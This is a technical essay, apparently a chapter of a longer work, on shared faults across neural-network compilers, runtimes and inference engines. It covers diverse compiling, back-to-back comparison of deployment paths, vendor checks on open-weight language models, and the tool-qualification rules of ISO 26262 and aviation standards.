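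The Boeing 777 has three identical primary flight computers. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) explains that the design also triplicates electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. Each computer contains three lanes that do the same calculation on different processors: an Intel 80486, a Motorola 68040 and an AMD 29050. Each processor needs its own Ada compiler. A fault in the Intel compiler would therefore affect one lane in each of the three computers, but the other two lanes in each computer would give a different result. Boeing needed a design like this because the safety target was a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour for a failure that could prevent a safe landing.

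Accounts differ on whether the three lanes run the same program. Ashmore and colleagues write that different teams developed the software for each lane. But Palin described software compiled for three processors with three compilers, which sounds like one program. Palin was posting to an Ada discussion group from an address at GEC-Marconi, which supplied the computers. Boeing had tried separate teams on an earlier project, the 7J7, but the teams asked so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. Either way, Ashmore and colleagues conclude that most of the dissimilarity between the lanes comes from the processors and compilers.

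The Space Shuttle's designers did the reverse. Four of its computers ran the main flight program, and a fifth ran a simpler backup that another company wrote without reusing any of the main program's code. But both programs were written in HAL/S and ran on identical IBM computers, so they probably shared a compiler too. The pedestrian detector in the earlier examples is similar, because its two teams designed different networks but used the same toolchain.

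These aircraft show that toolchain diversity is practical, but not how well it works. Ashmore and colleagues point out that neither Airbus nor Boeing made a specific claim about its effectiveness.

### One program compiled several ways

Engineers can also compile one program with two compilers, or with two sets of optimization flags, and compare the results as it runs. By 2015, engineers already used this method, called diverse compiling, to defend against compiler defects. *Evaluation of Diverse Compiling for Software-Fault Detection* (Höller, Kajtazovic and colleagues, 2015) tested whether it would also expose mistakes in the source code. It detected up to about 70% of memory-related bugs, such as uninitialized variables.

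The method works because compilers arrange memory differently. Suppose a routine adds 256 numbers to a running total that the programmer forgot to set to zero. In one build, the total's place in memory contains 0, and the answer is correct. In the other build, it contains 37.5 left over from an earlier calculation, so the answer is 37.5 too high. Testing the first build alone would miss the bug, but comparing the two builds' answers would reveal it. Two channels that run the same inference engine could benefit in the same way if engineers built the engine with a different compiler for each. The 70% is the best result, though, and it applies only to memory bugs. If the source code contains the wrong formula, every correct compiler will reproduce it.

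*Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) keeps the compiler the same and varies the source code. The tool uses the language model GPT-4o to rewrite a short C function in several ways, in C or in Go. It discards versions that do not compile or that fail the project's tests. A checking program then tries to prove that each remaining version returns the same result as the original for every possible input. The finished program runs the original and all the proven versions together, and stops if any two results differ.

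They tried this on 30 functions of 2 to 34 lines from six open-source projects. The checker proved 170 of the 600 rewritten versions equivalent, according to their results (their introduction gives 234). Full compiler optimization then made about a quarter of the previously distinct versions identical to another version. The same could happen to neural networks, since two layers written differently in Python can reach the compiler as the same graph.

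Galápagos was then tested on three real miscompilation bugs that were still unresolved in Clang, a C compiler built on LLVM. One made a program print −1 instead of −3. Galápagos combined the original function with ten rewritten versions for two of the bugs, and with two rewritten versions for the third. In all three cases the combined program stopped instead of returning the wrong answer. The same compiler processed every version but miscompiled only the original function.

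Giving the compiler different input can therefore be enough to avoid its bugs, as when the pooling bug affected only one of two networks. But the test covered only three bugs, and it favoured the method because the original functions were minimal examples that contained little besides the code that triggered each bug. Almost any rewriting would probably have avoided the bug. Neural networks leave less room for rewriting, because two teams that both use a standard convolution will normally call the same routine with similar settings.

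Exact comparison would also fail for most networks, because two correct routines for multiplying matrices usually differ in the last digits. Galápagos can stop at any difference because its checker has proved that the results should be identical. Running two versions took about twice as long as running one, which matters less for redundant channels because they already do the work twice.

### One clinical model trained on two stacks

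A study from August 2026 comes closer to neural networks in practical use. In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) trained the same model with two independent toolchains. One was PyTorch with its usual companion libraries, and the other was numbat, a framework they had written in the programming language Zig.

The model was Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with about 600 million weights. It was fine-tuned on 168,574 medical questions and answers, mostly from examinations, with the original weights frozen and about 10 million new ones trained beside them. Both stacks followed the same written specification and used 32-bit numbers throughout.

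Tran and Dang argue that "independent implementation" covers three different things, and tested each separately:

| Kind of independence | What differed | What stayed the same | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | PyTorch or numbat, with different kernels and training code | Specification, training data, GPU driver | Wrong arithmetic |
| Orchestration | Separately written training loops | numbat's kernels | Mistakes in the loop or in its connection to the kernels |
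| Runtime | Six programming languages calling numbat | numbat's kernels | Mistakes in scheduling and memory management |

Programs written in six languages provide only one test of the arithmetic if they all call the same kernels. Adding a third or fourth engine on top of the same kernel library gives a designer just as little protection from a wrong matrix product.

The comparison used each model's loss on 512 examples held out of training. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better. Before training, the losses on the two stacks matched to six decimal places. Over 42 measurements during training, they differed by 0.134% on average and by at most 0.316%.

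Tran and Dang consider this difference unbiased because it changed sign 12 times in 42 measurements. But a difference with no pattern would change sign about 20 times, and numbat's loss was 0.078% lower on average, so there may be a small consistent difference between the stacks. They also used only one random seed, so it is unclear how much two runs on the same stack would differ. Models with equal losses can also give different answers, as the comparisons of quantized models showed.

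The work exposed 17 faults that had gone unnoticed during development on one implementation. Five caused an obvious failure, such as running out of memory. The most damaging fault was in the code that prepared the text. Qwen3's conversation layout begins the model's last turn with an empty reasoning block, but one version of the pipeline used a generic layout. Its loss kept falling during training and nothing looked wrong, but the loss was 5.8% higher than the reference. Correcting the layout lowered the loss by 0.15.

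Two arithmetic faults, one in the gradient code for matrix multiplication, changed the loss by only 0.0003, about 500 times less. That is about a tenth of the final 0.0033 gap between the two correct stacks. According to the list of faults, comparing losses and gradients during training exposed both, but comparing only the final losses would probably have missed them.

Four faults appeared only when Tran and Dang called numbat from languages with different rules for threads and memory:

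- numbat stored a setting separately for each thread. The Go language can move a task to another thread partway through, where the setting was different, and training stopped with an error at a different layer each time.
- Go frees memory automatically when it runs short, but it could not see the memory on the GPU. By the twentieth update training was running 2.6 times slower, with correct results.
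- Rust allows only one owner for each piece of data, and numbat had no way to let two parts of the program hold the same array.
- One version evaluated the model without its newly trained weights, so the measured loss never improved.

Only the last of these faults gave wrong numbers, and according to the list, comparing losses also exposed it. So only the other three are clear examples of faults that a different language alone can find.

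Another weakness, which Tran and Dang acknowledge, is that they reconstructed the list from their development records instead of reintroducing each fault and running every check. For seven of the 17 faults, the list gives no check that exposed them. If they had fixed the faults in a different order, they might have credited different checks.

The layout fault matters most for redundant channels because it lay outside the toolchain. If both networks received their input from the same preparation code, the same wrong input would reach both, even if they were built with entirely different compilers. Wrong pixel scaling was also involved in more than half of the altered networks in Louloudakis's conversion experiments.

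### Different names, shared code

Toolchains with different names may still share components. The two stacks in the clinical study shared no training code, but they ran on one installation of NVIDIA's driver and CUDA, so a fault there could have affected both. Other toolchains may share LLVM or a kernel library. If two compilers read the same ONNX file, both inherit any mistake the converter made. If two teams start from the same published network definition and it contains a wrong constant, both toolchains will reproduce the error.

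Copied code is harder to notice because it does not appear in a list of the libraries that a program loads. The security company Oligo documented one such case, which it named ShadowMQ. In 2024 its researchers found that Meta's Llama Stack, a set of tools for running language models, handled messages between its processes in a way that could let outsiders run their own code on the server. They then found nearly identical code in four separate inference projects, namely NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server.

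Oligo traced the spread to developers copying from one another. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence of copying is less specific for NVIDIA's engine, which relied on a convenience function that anyone might use, so its developers could have made the same mistake independently.

The fixes did not spread in the same way. Meta corrected its code in October 2024, vLLM and NVIDIA in May 2025 and Modular in June 2025, and each did it differently. When Oligo published its account, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research engine, had none. Two channels on different engines could therefore have shared the flaw for months, and one could have kept it after the other's engine was fixed.

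ShadowMQ was a security flaw and did not cause calculation errors, but an attacker could have deliberately exploited it in both channels. The usual estimates of how often a rare input triggers a fault would not apply to such an attack. ShadowMQ is better evidence of shared code than the similar bug patterns that Liu and colleagues found across engines, because Oligo compared the files themselves. Developers copy code for fusing operations or managing memory as readily as code for passing messages, so arithmetic faults could probably spread the same way.

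A small shared part can be enough to make diverse programs fail together. Ashmore and colleagues mention a 1997 case in which faults planted in the start-up code caused common-mode failures in otherwise quite different programs. Before counting two toolchains as separate, an engineer should therefore list the libraries and versions each one loads and search the source code for files with a common origin.

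### Where to separate the two channels

The designers of the pedestrian detector may be able to separate only some parts of its two toolchains. Diversity is most valuable against faults that testing is unlikely to find, such as a kernel that fails only when the GPU is busy or only on unusual values.

The table ranks the separations by how many of these shared faults each would probably remove. The order is a judgement based on the bugs and incidents described so far, because nobody has measured how often faults at each level affect deployed models.

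| What differs between the channels | Shared faults removed | Cost in speed | Validation effort and new bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator, driver and kernel library | Wrong matrix products, driver errors, flaws in the chip's design | The slower chip sets the pace if the car waits for both | Highest: a second supplier, a full second set of tests, and perhaps less mature software |
| 2. Compiler and its code generator | Invalid rewrites, overwritten memory | Depends on how well the second compiler fuses operations | High: a second compiler to test again after every update |
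| 3. Number format and quantizer | Missing scales, 8-bit overflow, clipping | A 16-bit channel needs twice the memory of an 8-bit one | Low if one channel simply skips quantization |
| 4. Runtime | Stale or misrouted results, bad default settings | Usually small | Moderate: a second set of defaults to check |
| 5. Converter and input preparation | Swapped dimensions, wrong padding or pixel scaling | Little or none | Moderate, but tests expose most new bugs |
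| 6. Versions or settings of the same tools | Faults in a single release or optimization | Can be large if one channel uses less optimization | Low, but an old version may keep known bugs |

The first row ranks highest because the cuBLAS faults described earlier lasted through many releases and affected a routine that most networks use. Oak Ridge's ranking for nuclear equipment similarly puts different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs first and different versions of one design last. Changing the chip also requires a different driver and usually a different kernel library, but not necessarily a different compiler. For example, PyTorch's newer compiler uses Triton to generate code for both NVIDIA and AMD chips.

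Using a second compiler for a redundant model helps less if both compilers still send the heavy arithmetic to the same kernel library. In general, using different tools at one level of the toolchain leaves everything below that level shared, unless the designers check that the lower levels differ too.

Skipping quantization in one channel probably gives the most benefit for the effort. It removes a step from that channel instead of adding a second tool with its own bugs. The two channels then run different kernels for much of their work, and the unquantized one does not lose precision on the inputs that quantization makes hard. The unquantized model uses more memory and runs more slowly, which may rule it out on a small chip.

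Separate input preparation is a low priority because faults in preparing inputs tend to be visible, but it takes little work, and the clinical study shows that some of these faults are not visible. One team should write the code for each channel, working from the network's original training recipe.

Different versions of the same tools protect only against faults confined to some releases, such as the NVFP4 scaling bug. Updating one channel before the others also gives engineers time to find errors in the new version. Oak Ridge describes how all three of the main command computers on the International Space Station failed in April 2001, a few days after new software was installed. One failure was independent, but the other two had a common cause, and analysts suspected an error in the new software. However, Ashmore and colleagues point out that an old version is a poor choice if the new one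 fixes a problem that affects safety.

A reasonable design would leave the first channel unchanged, with an 8-bit network passing through ONNX to one maker's compiler and accelerator. The second channel would use 16-bit numbers, a compiler that reads PyTorch's own exported graph, and another maker's accelerator. The channels would still share PyTorch, and perhaps LLVM and the camera's software. Each channel would need its own testing, and under the precaution Littlewood and colleagues recommend, an update to either toolchain would restart the pair's count of failure-free tests.

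### When one good toolchain is safer

The money and time spent on a second toolchain could instead go into testing the first. A popular toolchain also has many users who report bugs, while a second one chosen for its differences may have few. In the clinical study, Tran and Dang attribute none of the faults they describe in detail to PyTorch. The faults they clearly locate were in numbat or the code around it, so adding the new stack introduced many of the faults that the comparison then found. They estimate that running a second stack costs about as much as running the first, but that leaves out the work of writing it.

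Whether a weaker second toolchain is still worthwhile depends on where its errors fall. Suppose it makes channel B fail on an extra fraction e of all inputs, and let w be the chance that channel A is also wrong on one of those inputs. The second toolchain then adds w·e joint failures and removes those caused by the shared fault, which in the earlier example came to 8.1 per million inputs. It reduces joint failures overall if

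w·e < 0.0000081.

If the errors are unrelated and A fails on one input in a thousand, w is 0.001. Channel B could then fail on up to 8,100 more inputs per million, raising its failure rate to about nine times the original, before the second toolchain did more harm than good. But if the extra errors fall on images that are hard for any detector, w might be 0.1 and the limit would be 81 per million, an increase of only 8% in B's failure rate. At that limit, a test of 5,500 images would produce less than one extra error on average, so the designers could easily exceed the limit without knowing it.

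The larger value of w may be more accurate for small numerical differences, which mostly change answers that were nearly tied. It is probably too high for compiler bugs, because what triggers them has little to do with how hard an image is. The argument for using one toolchain is therefore stronger when the alternative is less accurate than when it only has different bugs.

False alarms and needless stops are a more certain drawback, because each extra one counts even if only one channel produces it. DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the 1990s, warned that monitoring dissimilar versions makes a system more likely to lose its function when the monitor reacts to real errors or to brief differences that exceed its threshold. The National Academies quote this passage and add that the standard did not require diversity. A manufacturer that wanted to use diversity to replace some of the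 normal verification had to persuade the regulator. The standard's stated reason for caution was that the degree of protection from diversity "is not usually measurable".

However, the bugs that Google's fuzzers found in XLA showed that a shared fault can remain despite extensive testing and long service. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei, which disabled the automatic brakes, the thrust reversers and the panels that help the wheels grip. The pilots braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Ashmore and colleagues report that the software had run for more than 8.7 million flight cycles without this problem.

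On the A320, Airbus developed all four versions of the software to the strictest standard available and treated the diversity among them as an extra precaution, never as a reason to relax the work on any of them. The same rule would suit the pedestrian detector. The designers should use the second toolchain for one of two detectors only if they would trust it to run a car's only detector.

Designers with only one toolchain that meets this standard could use a backup that needs no neural network. The Shuttle's backup program had about 12,000 words of instructions, and its developers kept it simple so they could test it exhaustively. A car's backup could be a radar and a short conventional program that brakes when something ahead is too close. Such a program would probably miss more pedestrians than a second network, but a faulty convolution routine could not affect it.

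## Comparing deployment paths back to back, and what safety standards ask

A second toolchain can be useful even if it never goes into the car. The designers can run each network on it in the laboratory and compare the outputs with those from the car's own path. The second path can be slow and need a large computer, because it runs only during testing. Unlabelled camera recordings are enough for this back-to-back comparison, because it tests only whether the car's path computes what the trained network specifies.

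### The procedure

For the pedestrian detector, the designers would go through these steps once for each channel:

1. Choose a reference path that shares as little as possible with the car's. The original PyTorch network, uncompiled and running in 32-bit numbers on an ordinary CPU, leaves out the converter, compiler, quantizer, accelerator and GPU kernel library. It can still be wrong, so engineers should repeat doubtful calculations in 64 bits.
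2. Fix the inputs and the preprocessing. Both paths should start from the same saved camera frames. In one run, each path uses its own preparation code, which can reveal a wrong pixel scaling. In another, both receive the same prepared array, so any difference comes from the network's own arithmetic.
3. Compare the arrays that pass between layers as well as the final decisions. Saving these arrays can change the compiled code and hide a bug, as Google found with XLA. The final decisions should therefore come from the exact build that will go into the car, on the car's type of chip.
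4. Set the tolerances before looking at the results. Engineers can run several correct configurations, measure how far apart their outputs are, and set each limit just above that range. They should then plant some faults to see whether the limits catch them.
5. Investigate every excess until someone can name its cause. Suppose the car brakes when a score exceeds 0.5. Scores of 0.5003 and 0.4998 lead to different decisions, but rounding probably explains them. Scores of 0.92 and 0.71 lead to the same decision, but a gap that large suggests a fault.
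6. Repeat the comparison after any change to the network, the chip, or any version or setting in the toolchain. Inputs that exposed earlier faults should stay in the set.

An 8-bit network needs two comparisons, because quantization is expected to change its outputs. The designers can first check the quantized network against the original on labelled images, as for any quantized file. They can then compare the chip's outputs with those of a reference program that does the same integer arithmetic. The tolerance for the second comparison can be very tight, since correct integer kernels normally differ only in their final rounding.

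*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compared deployments of three language models with a trusted reference. Distinguishing a 4-bit version from the 16-bit original almost perfectly took about 300 tokens using only the generated text, but two tokens using compressed copies of the model's intermediate arrays. When both paths choose the same token, the text contains no direct evidence of a difference, but the intermediate arrays usually do. A detector that outputs only yes or no gives even less evidence than a token.

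### How many inputs are enough

Suppose the two paths disagree beyond the tolerance on a fraction p of the inputs that the car will meet. The chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show that the paths disagree on no more than one input in 100,000, the designers therefore need 300,000 inputs without a disagreement. The number grows if they find disagreements that they cannot dismiss as rounding:

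| Disagreements found | 95% upper bound on p | Inputs needed for a bound of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,051,000 |

In practice, engineers would normally fix a real fault when they found it. The new build would then need its own 300,000 inputs.

The inputs must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 300,000 in under three hours, but neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. Taking one frame every ten seconds would require about 830 hours of driving. Those hours should include the weather, light and roads that the car will meet, because the bound applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Computing time is a smaller problem, since a reference path that handles one image a second would finish in about three and a half days.

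These figures apply to the compiler fault in the earlier example, which took effect on one input in 100,000 and then made each channel fail nine times in ten. Comparing channel A's two paths on 300,000 inputs would have a 93% chance of exposing it. Testing channel B on the same inputs would raise this only to 95%, because the few inputs that trigger the fault in one network also trigger it in the other. Testing B on 300,000 different inputs would raise it to 99.5%. Designers worried about shared faults should therefore use separate recordings for the two channels.

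Engineers should add inputs they expect to cause trouble, such as a completely black frame, glare that saturates the sensor, or arrays filled with the largest values a layer can produce. Fuzzers often missed the torch.compile bugs because they never tried such extreme values. The added inputs do not count towards n, because they are not representative of what the car will see.

### Faults that a comparison misses

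A fault that affects one input in ten million has only a 3% chance of appearing in a test of 300,000 inputs. In a car processing 30 frames a second, it would occur about once every 93 hours on average.

Some triggers do not depend on the input. One of the cuBLAS faults occurred only on a busy GPU, so a comparison on an idle chip would have missed it. *The Benchmark Gap*, by Fireworks, a company that runs other developers' models, describes a fault that appeared only under the heavy load of a launch day. The company's servers returned empty replies marked as successful, so customers' programs did not retry. The detector's comparison should therefore run while the car's other software is competing for the same chip.

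The comparison also misses faults introduced before the two paths split, which would affect two separate toolchains as well. Starting the reference from the original PyTorch network instead of the ONNX file exposes the converter's mistakes, but not mistakes in the network's definition. Both paths will reproduce the network's errors, such as failing to detect pedestrians it never learned to recognize.

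A wider tolerance lets more small errors go undetected. Karvonen and colleagues planted a bug that, for 1% of tokens, chose at random between the model's top two candidates, ignoring their probabilities. When the reference and the faulty deployment used the same type of GPU and the same setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the bug in all three models. When they widened the tolerance to cover two types of GPU and several setups, their standard test could no longer reliably detect the bug in one of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

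The standard test averaged the differences over many tokens. A method that gave more weight to rare, large differences did detect the bug. For the pedestrian detector, this suggests counting the frames where the difference exceeds a limit, or recording the largest difference, instead of relying on an average.

Comparing deployment paths also requires deciding which differences are acceptable. Karvonen and colleagues found that, for the same Qwen model, Hugging Face's software differed from vLLM about as much as vLLM with some stored values quantized to 8 bits differed from vLLM without that quantization. Neither engine was necessarily wrong, but the researchers left the Hugging Face runs out of their main acceptable range because including them would have hidden real changes.

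### Language models that disagree with themselves

The detector normally runs with a fixed batch size, so each path should give the same result every time. A language model on a busy server may not, because its batch size can vary. Thinking Machines sent a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, which should have produced identical answers. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

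The server's changing load caused these differences by changing the batch size and with it the order of addition. How the engine divides up a single request also matters. Suppose a kernel sums over 128 earlier tokens in blocks of 32. If the engine processes the tokens together, it uses four full blocks. If it already has 80 in storage and adds 48 new ones separately, it uses five blocks, two of them partly empty, so the rounding can differ even though the text is the same.

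Thinking Machines wrote kernels that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. They were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test with a smaller model. They make exact comparison possible on one type of chip with one version of the software, but two different deployment paths will still round differently.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs also change a model's answers. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, because rounding differences in the first few tokens can lead to a completely different argument. Comparing two finished texts is therefore a poor test, because the two paths no longer receive the same input after the first different word.

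Karvonen and colleagues solved this by having the reference check the other path's text instead of writing its own. Both paths use the same random numbers. At each position, the reference reads the text written so far and calculates which token it would have chosen. If ℓᵢ is the reference's raw score for token i, T the temperature and gᵢ the shared random number for that token, the reference picks the token with the largest ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ. For the token t that the other path chose, the difference is

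δ = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓₜ + T·gₜ).

If both paths choose the same token, δ is zero. A small δ means the two tokens were nearly tied, so rounding could explain the change, while a large δ suggests a fault. In correct deployments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Because the reference always continues from the other path's text, one changed token does not invalidate the rest of the comparison.

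### Moonshot's vendor checks

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi language models, and many other companies sell access to them. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that K2's performance varied between these vendors and that customers had no easy way to check it. The K2 Vendor Verifier sends a fixed set of requests to a vendor and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It mainly tests tool calls, in which the model uses another program to do something, such as search the web.

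The main measure is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). Precision, P, is the share of the vendor's tool calls that came on requests where Moonshot's service also made one. Recall, R, is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that came on requests where the vendor also made one. EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, a version of the test for K2 Thinking, has 2,000 requests and a rough pass mark of about 0.73. Karvonen and colleagues report that some K2 vendors reached a similarity of only 61% to 72%.

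vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what the test revealed about one widely used engine. Moonshot's service made 1,286 valid tool calls in 4,000 requests, whereas K2 on vLLM made 218. None of the three causes lay in the arithmetic:

- vLLM passed on only those settings that the model's text-formatting code declared by name, as a security measure. It therefore dropped the setting that adds a marker for the start of the model's turn, and the model often carried on the conversation in plain text instead of replying.
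- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the formatting code then printed the list itself into the prompt.
- The code that reads tool calls expected their labels in one exact form and threw away otherwise valid calls that had another.

After the first two fixes, the F1 score was 0.836 and the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Most of the remaining invalid calls named tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting the model to the offered tools, but vLLM did not do so at the time.

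The first cause could have affected other models whose formatting code hides its settings in the same way. The engineer who found it therefore proposed a change to vLLM as well as to Kimi's files. Two redundant models with such formatting code could both have lost the marker when run on vLLM.

The Vendor Verifier is a coarse test. Moonshot requires a temperature of 1.0 for its thinking models, so even its own service will not always make the same decision twice. The pass mark is 0.73, so about a quarter of the tool calls need not match. The test easily detected vLLM's failure, but it would probably miss a fault that changed one decision in a hundred.

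Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a broader successor, released with the K2.6 model. Moonshot had traced many complaints to wrong sampling settings, so the new test first checks that a vendor enforces the right ones. It then measures image reading, long mathematical reasoning, tool calls and programming. The long problems are meant to expose quantization damage and faults in stored intermediate results, which short tests can miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, publishes a similar tool for its own models.

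The most recent results come from Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), which covers 103 services in October and early November 2026. For each model, Artificial Analysis ran its own reference copy from the official weights. It gave every service the same tests of tool calling, scientific reasoning and long documents, and expressed the average result as a percentage of the reference's:

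| Model | Services tested | Below the reference | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 0 | 97.5 to 101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2 to 99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6 to 104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2 to 104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0 to 101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4 to 99.9 |

A service counted as below the reference only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay under 100. These intervals extended about 4.3 points on each side, so a service could score several points below 100 and still pass.

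Settings and text handling caused most of the low scores, as they had with K2 on vLLM. One service limited GLM-5.3's answers to 16,384 tokens and scored 7.6% on the reasoning test, compared with 63.6% for the reference. Low precision did little harm. All three services that ran GLM-5.3 Flash in a 4-bit format matched an 8-bit reference.

The two weak Muse Spark services both converted text such as booking numbers into numeric values when calling tools, which made many calls fail, though their other scores were normal. Artificial Analysis does not name the software behind the fault, so it is unclear whether it had a single source. All the references ran on vLLM or SGLang with NVIDIA chips, so a fault in that software could lower the reference scores and those of many services together.

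### ISO 26262 and the detector's compiler

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. It assigns each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest. Part 8 of the second edition, which ISO (2018) still lists as current, includes rules on confidence in software tools.

Developers first decide whether a tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. If they can argue that it could not, its tool impact is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2. They then judge how likely they are to prevent or detect such an error. Tool error detection is TD1 if their confidence is high, TD2 if it is medium, and TD3 in all other cases. The two ratings give a tool confidence level:

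| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

According to *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*, published by the tool-qualification company Validas, tools need formal qualification at TCL2 and TCL3 but not at TCL1.

The detector's compiler is clearly TI2, because a miscompilation changes the code that runs in the car. Its detection rating depends on the tests around it. If the designers only measure the compiled detector's accuracy on 5,000 labelled images, they would notice a bug that spoiled every image but almost certainly miss one that affected one in 100,000. TD3 therefore seems right, which puts the compiler at TCL3.

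If they add the back-to-back comparison on the car's own chip after every change, they can argue for TD1 and therefore TCL1. The compiler would then need no qualification, even though the compiler itself is unchanged. Because the comparison covers every step from PyTorch to the chip's output, the same argument applies to the converter, the runtime and, with the two-stage comparison, the quantizer.

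A comparison can miss rare triggers, which weakens this argument because Validas describes TCL1 as requiring that all potential errors are highly likely to be detected. The standard sets no number for "high" confidence, so an assessor might rate 300,000 inputs without a disagreement as TD1 or only as TD2.

According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*, the choice among four qualification methods depends on both the tool's confidence level and the ASIL. The methods are a record of earlier use, an evaluation of how the supplier developed the tool, validation of the tool, and development under a safety standard. At ASIL D, ISO 26262 highly recommends the last two for both TCL2 and TCL3, so the difference between these levels matters less than at ASIL C, where a tool at TCL2 can rely on the first two. A record of use counts only if the earlier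 use was comparable, which is hard to show for a compiler that changes with every release.

The program that compares the outputs is also a TI2 tool, because an error could reach the car if the program failed to report a disagreement. Engineers can check it by planting faults and confirming that it reports them.

ISO 26262 also explicitly recommends back-to-back testing, which compares a model with the code generated from it. Part 6, on software, recommends the method at ASIL A and B and highly recommends it at C and D. The recommendation was meant for models of control systems, such as an engineer's simulation of a brake controller, but the method suits a trained network equally well. If the tests do not run on the car's own hardware, the developers must analyse how the test environment differs from it.

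Comparing the two channels does not show whether they are independent. Part 9 lets designers split an ASIL D requirement between two redundant elements, each developed to a lower level, but only if an analysis of dependent failures shows that the elements are sufficiently independent. The analysis covers cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes the other fail, and common-cause failures, which a shared compiler could produce. The first edition of Part 9, from 2011, required any software tools used for both elements to meet the requirements for ASIL D. Under that rule, splitting the detector into two ASIL B channels would not have relaxed the requirements on their shared compiler.

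### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification rather than a full standard, supplements ISO 26262 for AI in road vehicles. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI components (ISO, 2024). Missing a pedestrian that the network never learned to recognize is an insufficient output, and a miscompilation is a systematic error.

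The document offers no specific guidance on software tools that use AI. That exclusion does not cover an ordinary compiler, which processes a neural network but does not use one. An abstract of ISO's draft lists tools that support AI among the draft's subjects. ISO published the document in December 2024 and moved it to stage 90.92 in February 2026, which means ISO intends to revise it.

### Aviation rules

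Aircraft software follows DO-178C, the successor to the standard that was cautious about diversity. Its rules on tools, and those in its companion document DO-330, are based on an idea similar to ISO 26262's. A tool needs qualification only if developers use it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required step without checking its output. Compilers usually don't need qualification because developers test the compiled program. At Level A, the strictest, developers must also examine any machine code that they cannot trace directly to the source code.

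If developers did not check a compiler's output, the compiler could put an error into the aircraft, so at Level A it would need TQL-1, the most demanding of five tool qualification levels. A comparison program can only miss an error, so it normally needs TQL-5, the least demanding. It would need TQL-4 at Levels A and B if developers used its results to justify skipping other checks.

Tracing machine code to source is harder for a neural network because the weights determine its behaviour more than the instructions do. Delseny and colleagues list this among the main differences between machine learning and conventional software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has addressed it with "learning assurance", a set of objectives for developing trained models. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work with them.

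The objectives on implementation closely match the problem of shared toolchains. For each conversion or optimization of a trained model, developers should identify the tools and hardware involved and any assumptions behind them, and verify that the change has not harmed the model's required properties. They should also assess how differences between the training computer and the aircraft's computer could affect the results. A back-to-back comparison is an obvious way to do both the verification and the assessment.

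The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation. The industry standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE were also preparing a machine learning standard, called ED-324 or ARP6983. It was still unfinished when *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) appeared. That paper distinguishes a trained model from the exact written description that implementers work from, and examines what it means for an implementation to preserve the model's meaning.

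### Sizewell B and exact model formats

A proof can cover every input, which testing can never do. In the early 1990s, Nuclear Electric did not want to rely on a compiler for the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Its engineers read the machine code back out of the memory chips, translated it and the source code into the language of an analysis tool called MALPAS, and used the tool to show that the two were equivalent. This could catch a compiler fault however rare its trigger, as well as mistakes in linking the program or loading it onto the chips. Pavey and Winsborrow described the method in *The Computer Journal* in 1993.

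The same check would be difficult for the pedestrian detector, because rounding differences keep even acceptable compiled code from being exactly equivalent to the source. An 8-bit integer network is a better candidate because its sums are exact. Engineers could also limit the proof to a few heavily used routines, such as the main convolution.

An equivalence proof also needs an exact definition of what the network should compute, which interchange formats do not always provide. If a format does not specify how an operation rounds or treats the edge of an image, two tools can follow it correctly and give different results, and comparing them cannot show which is right.

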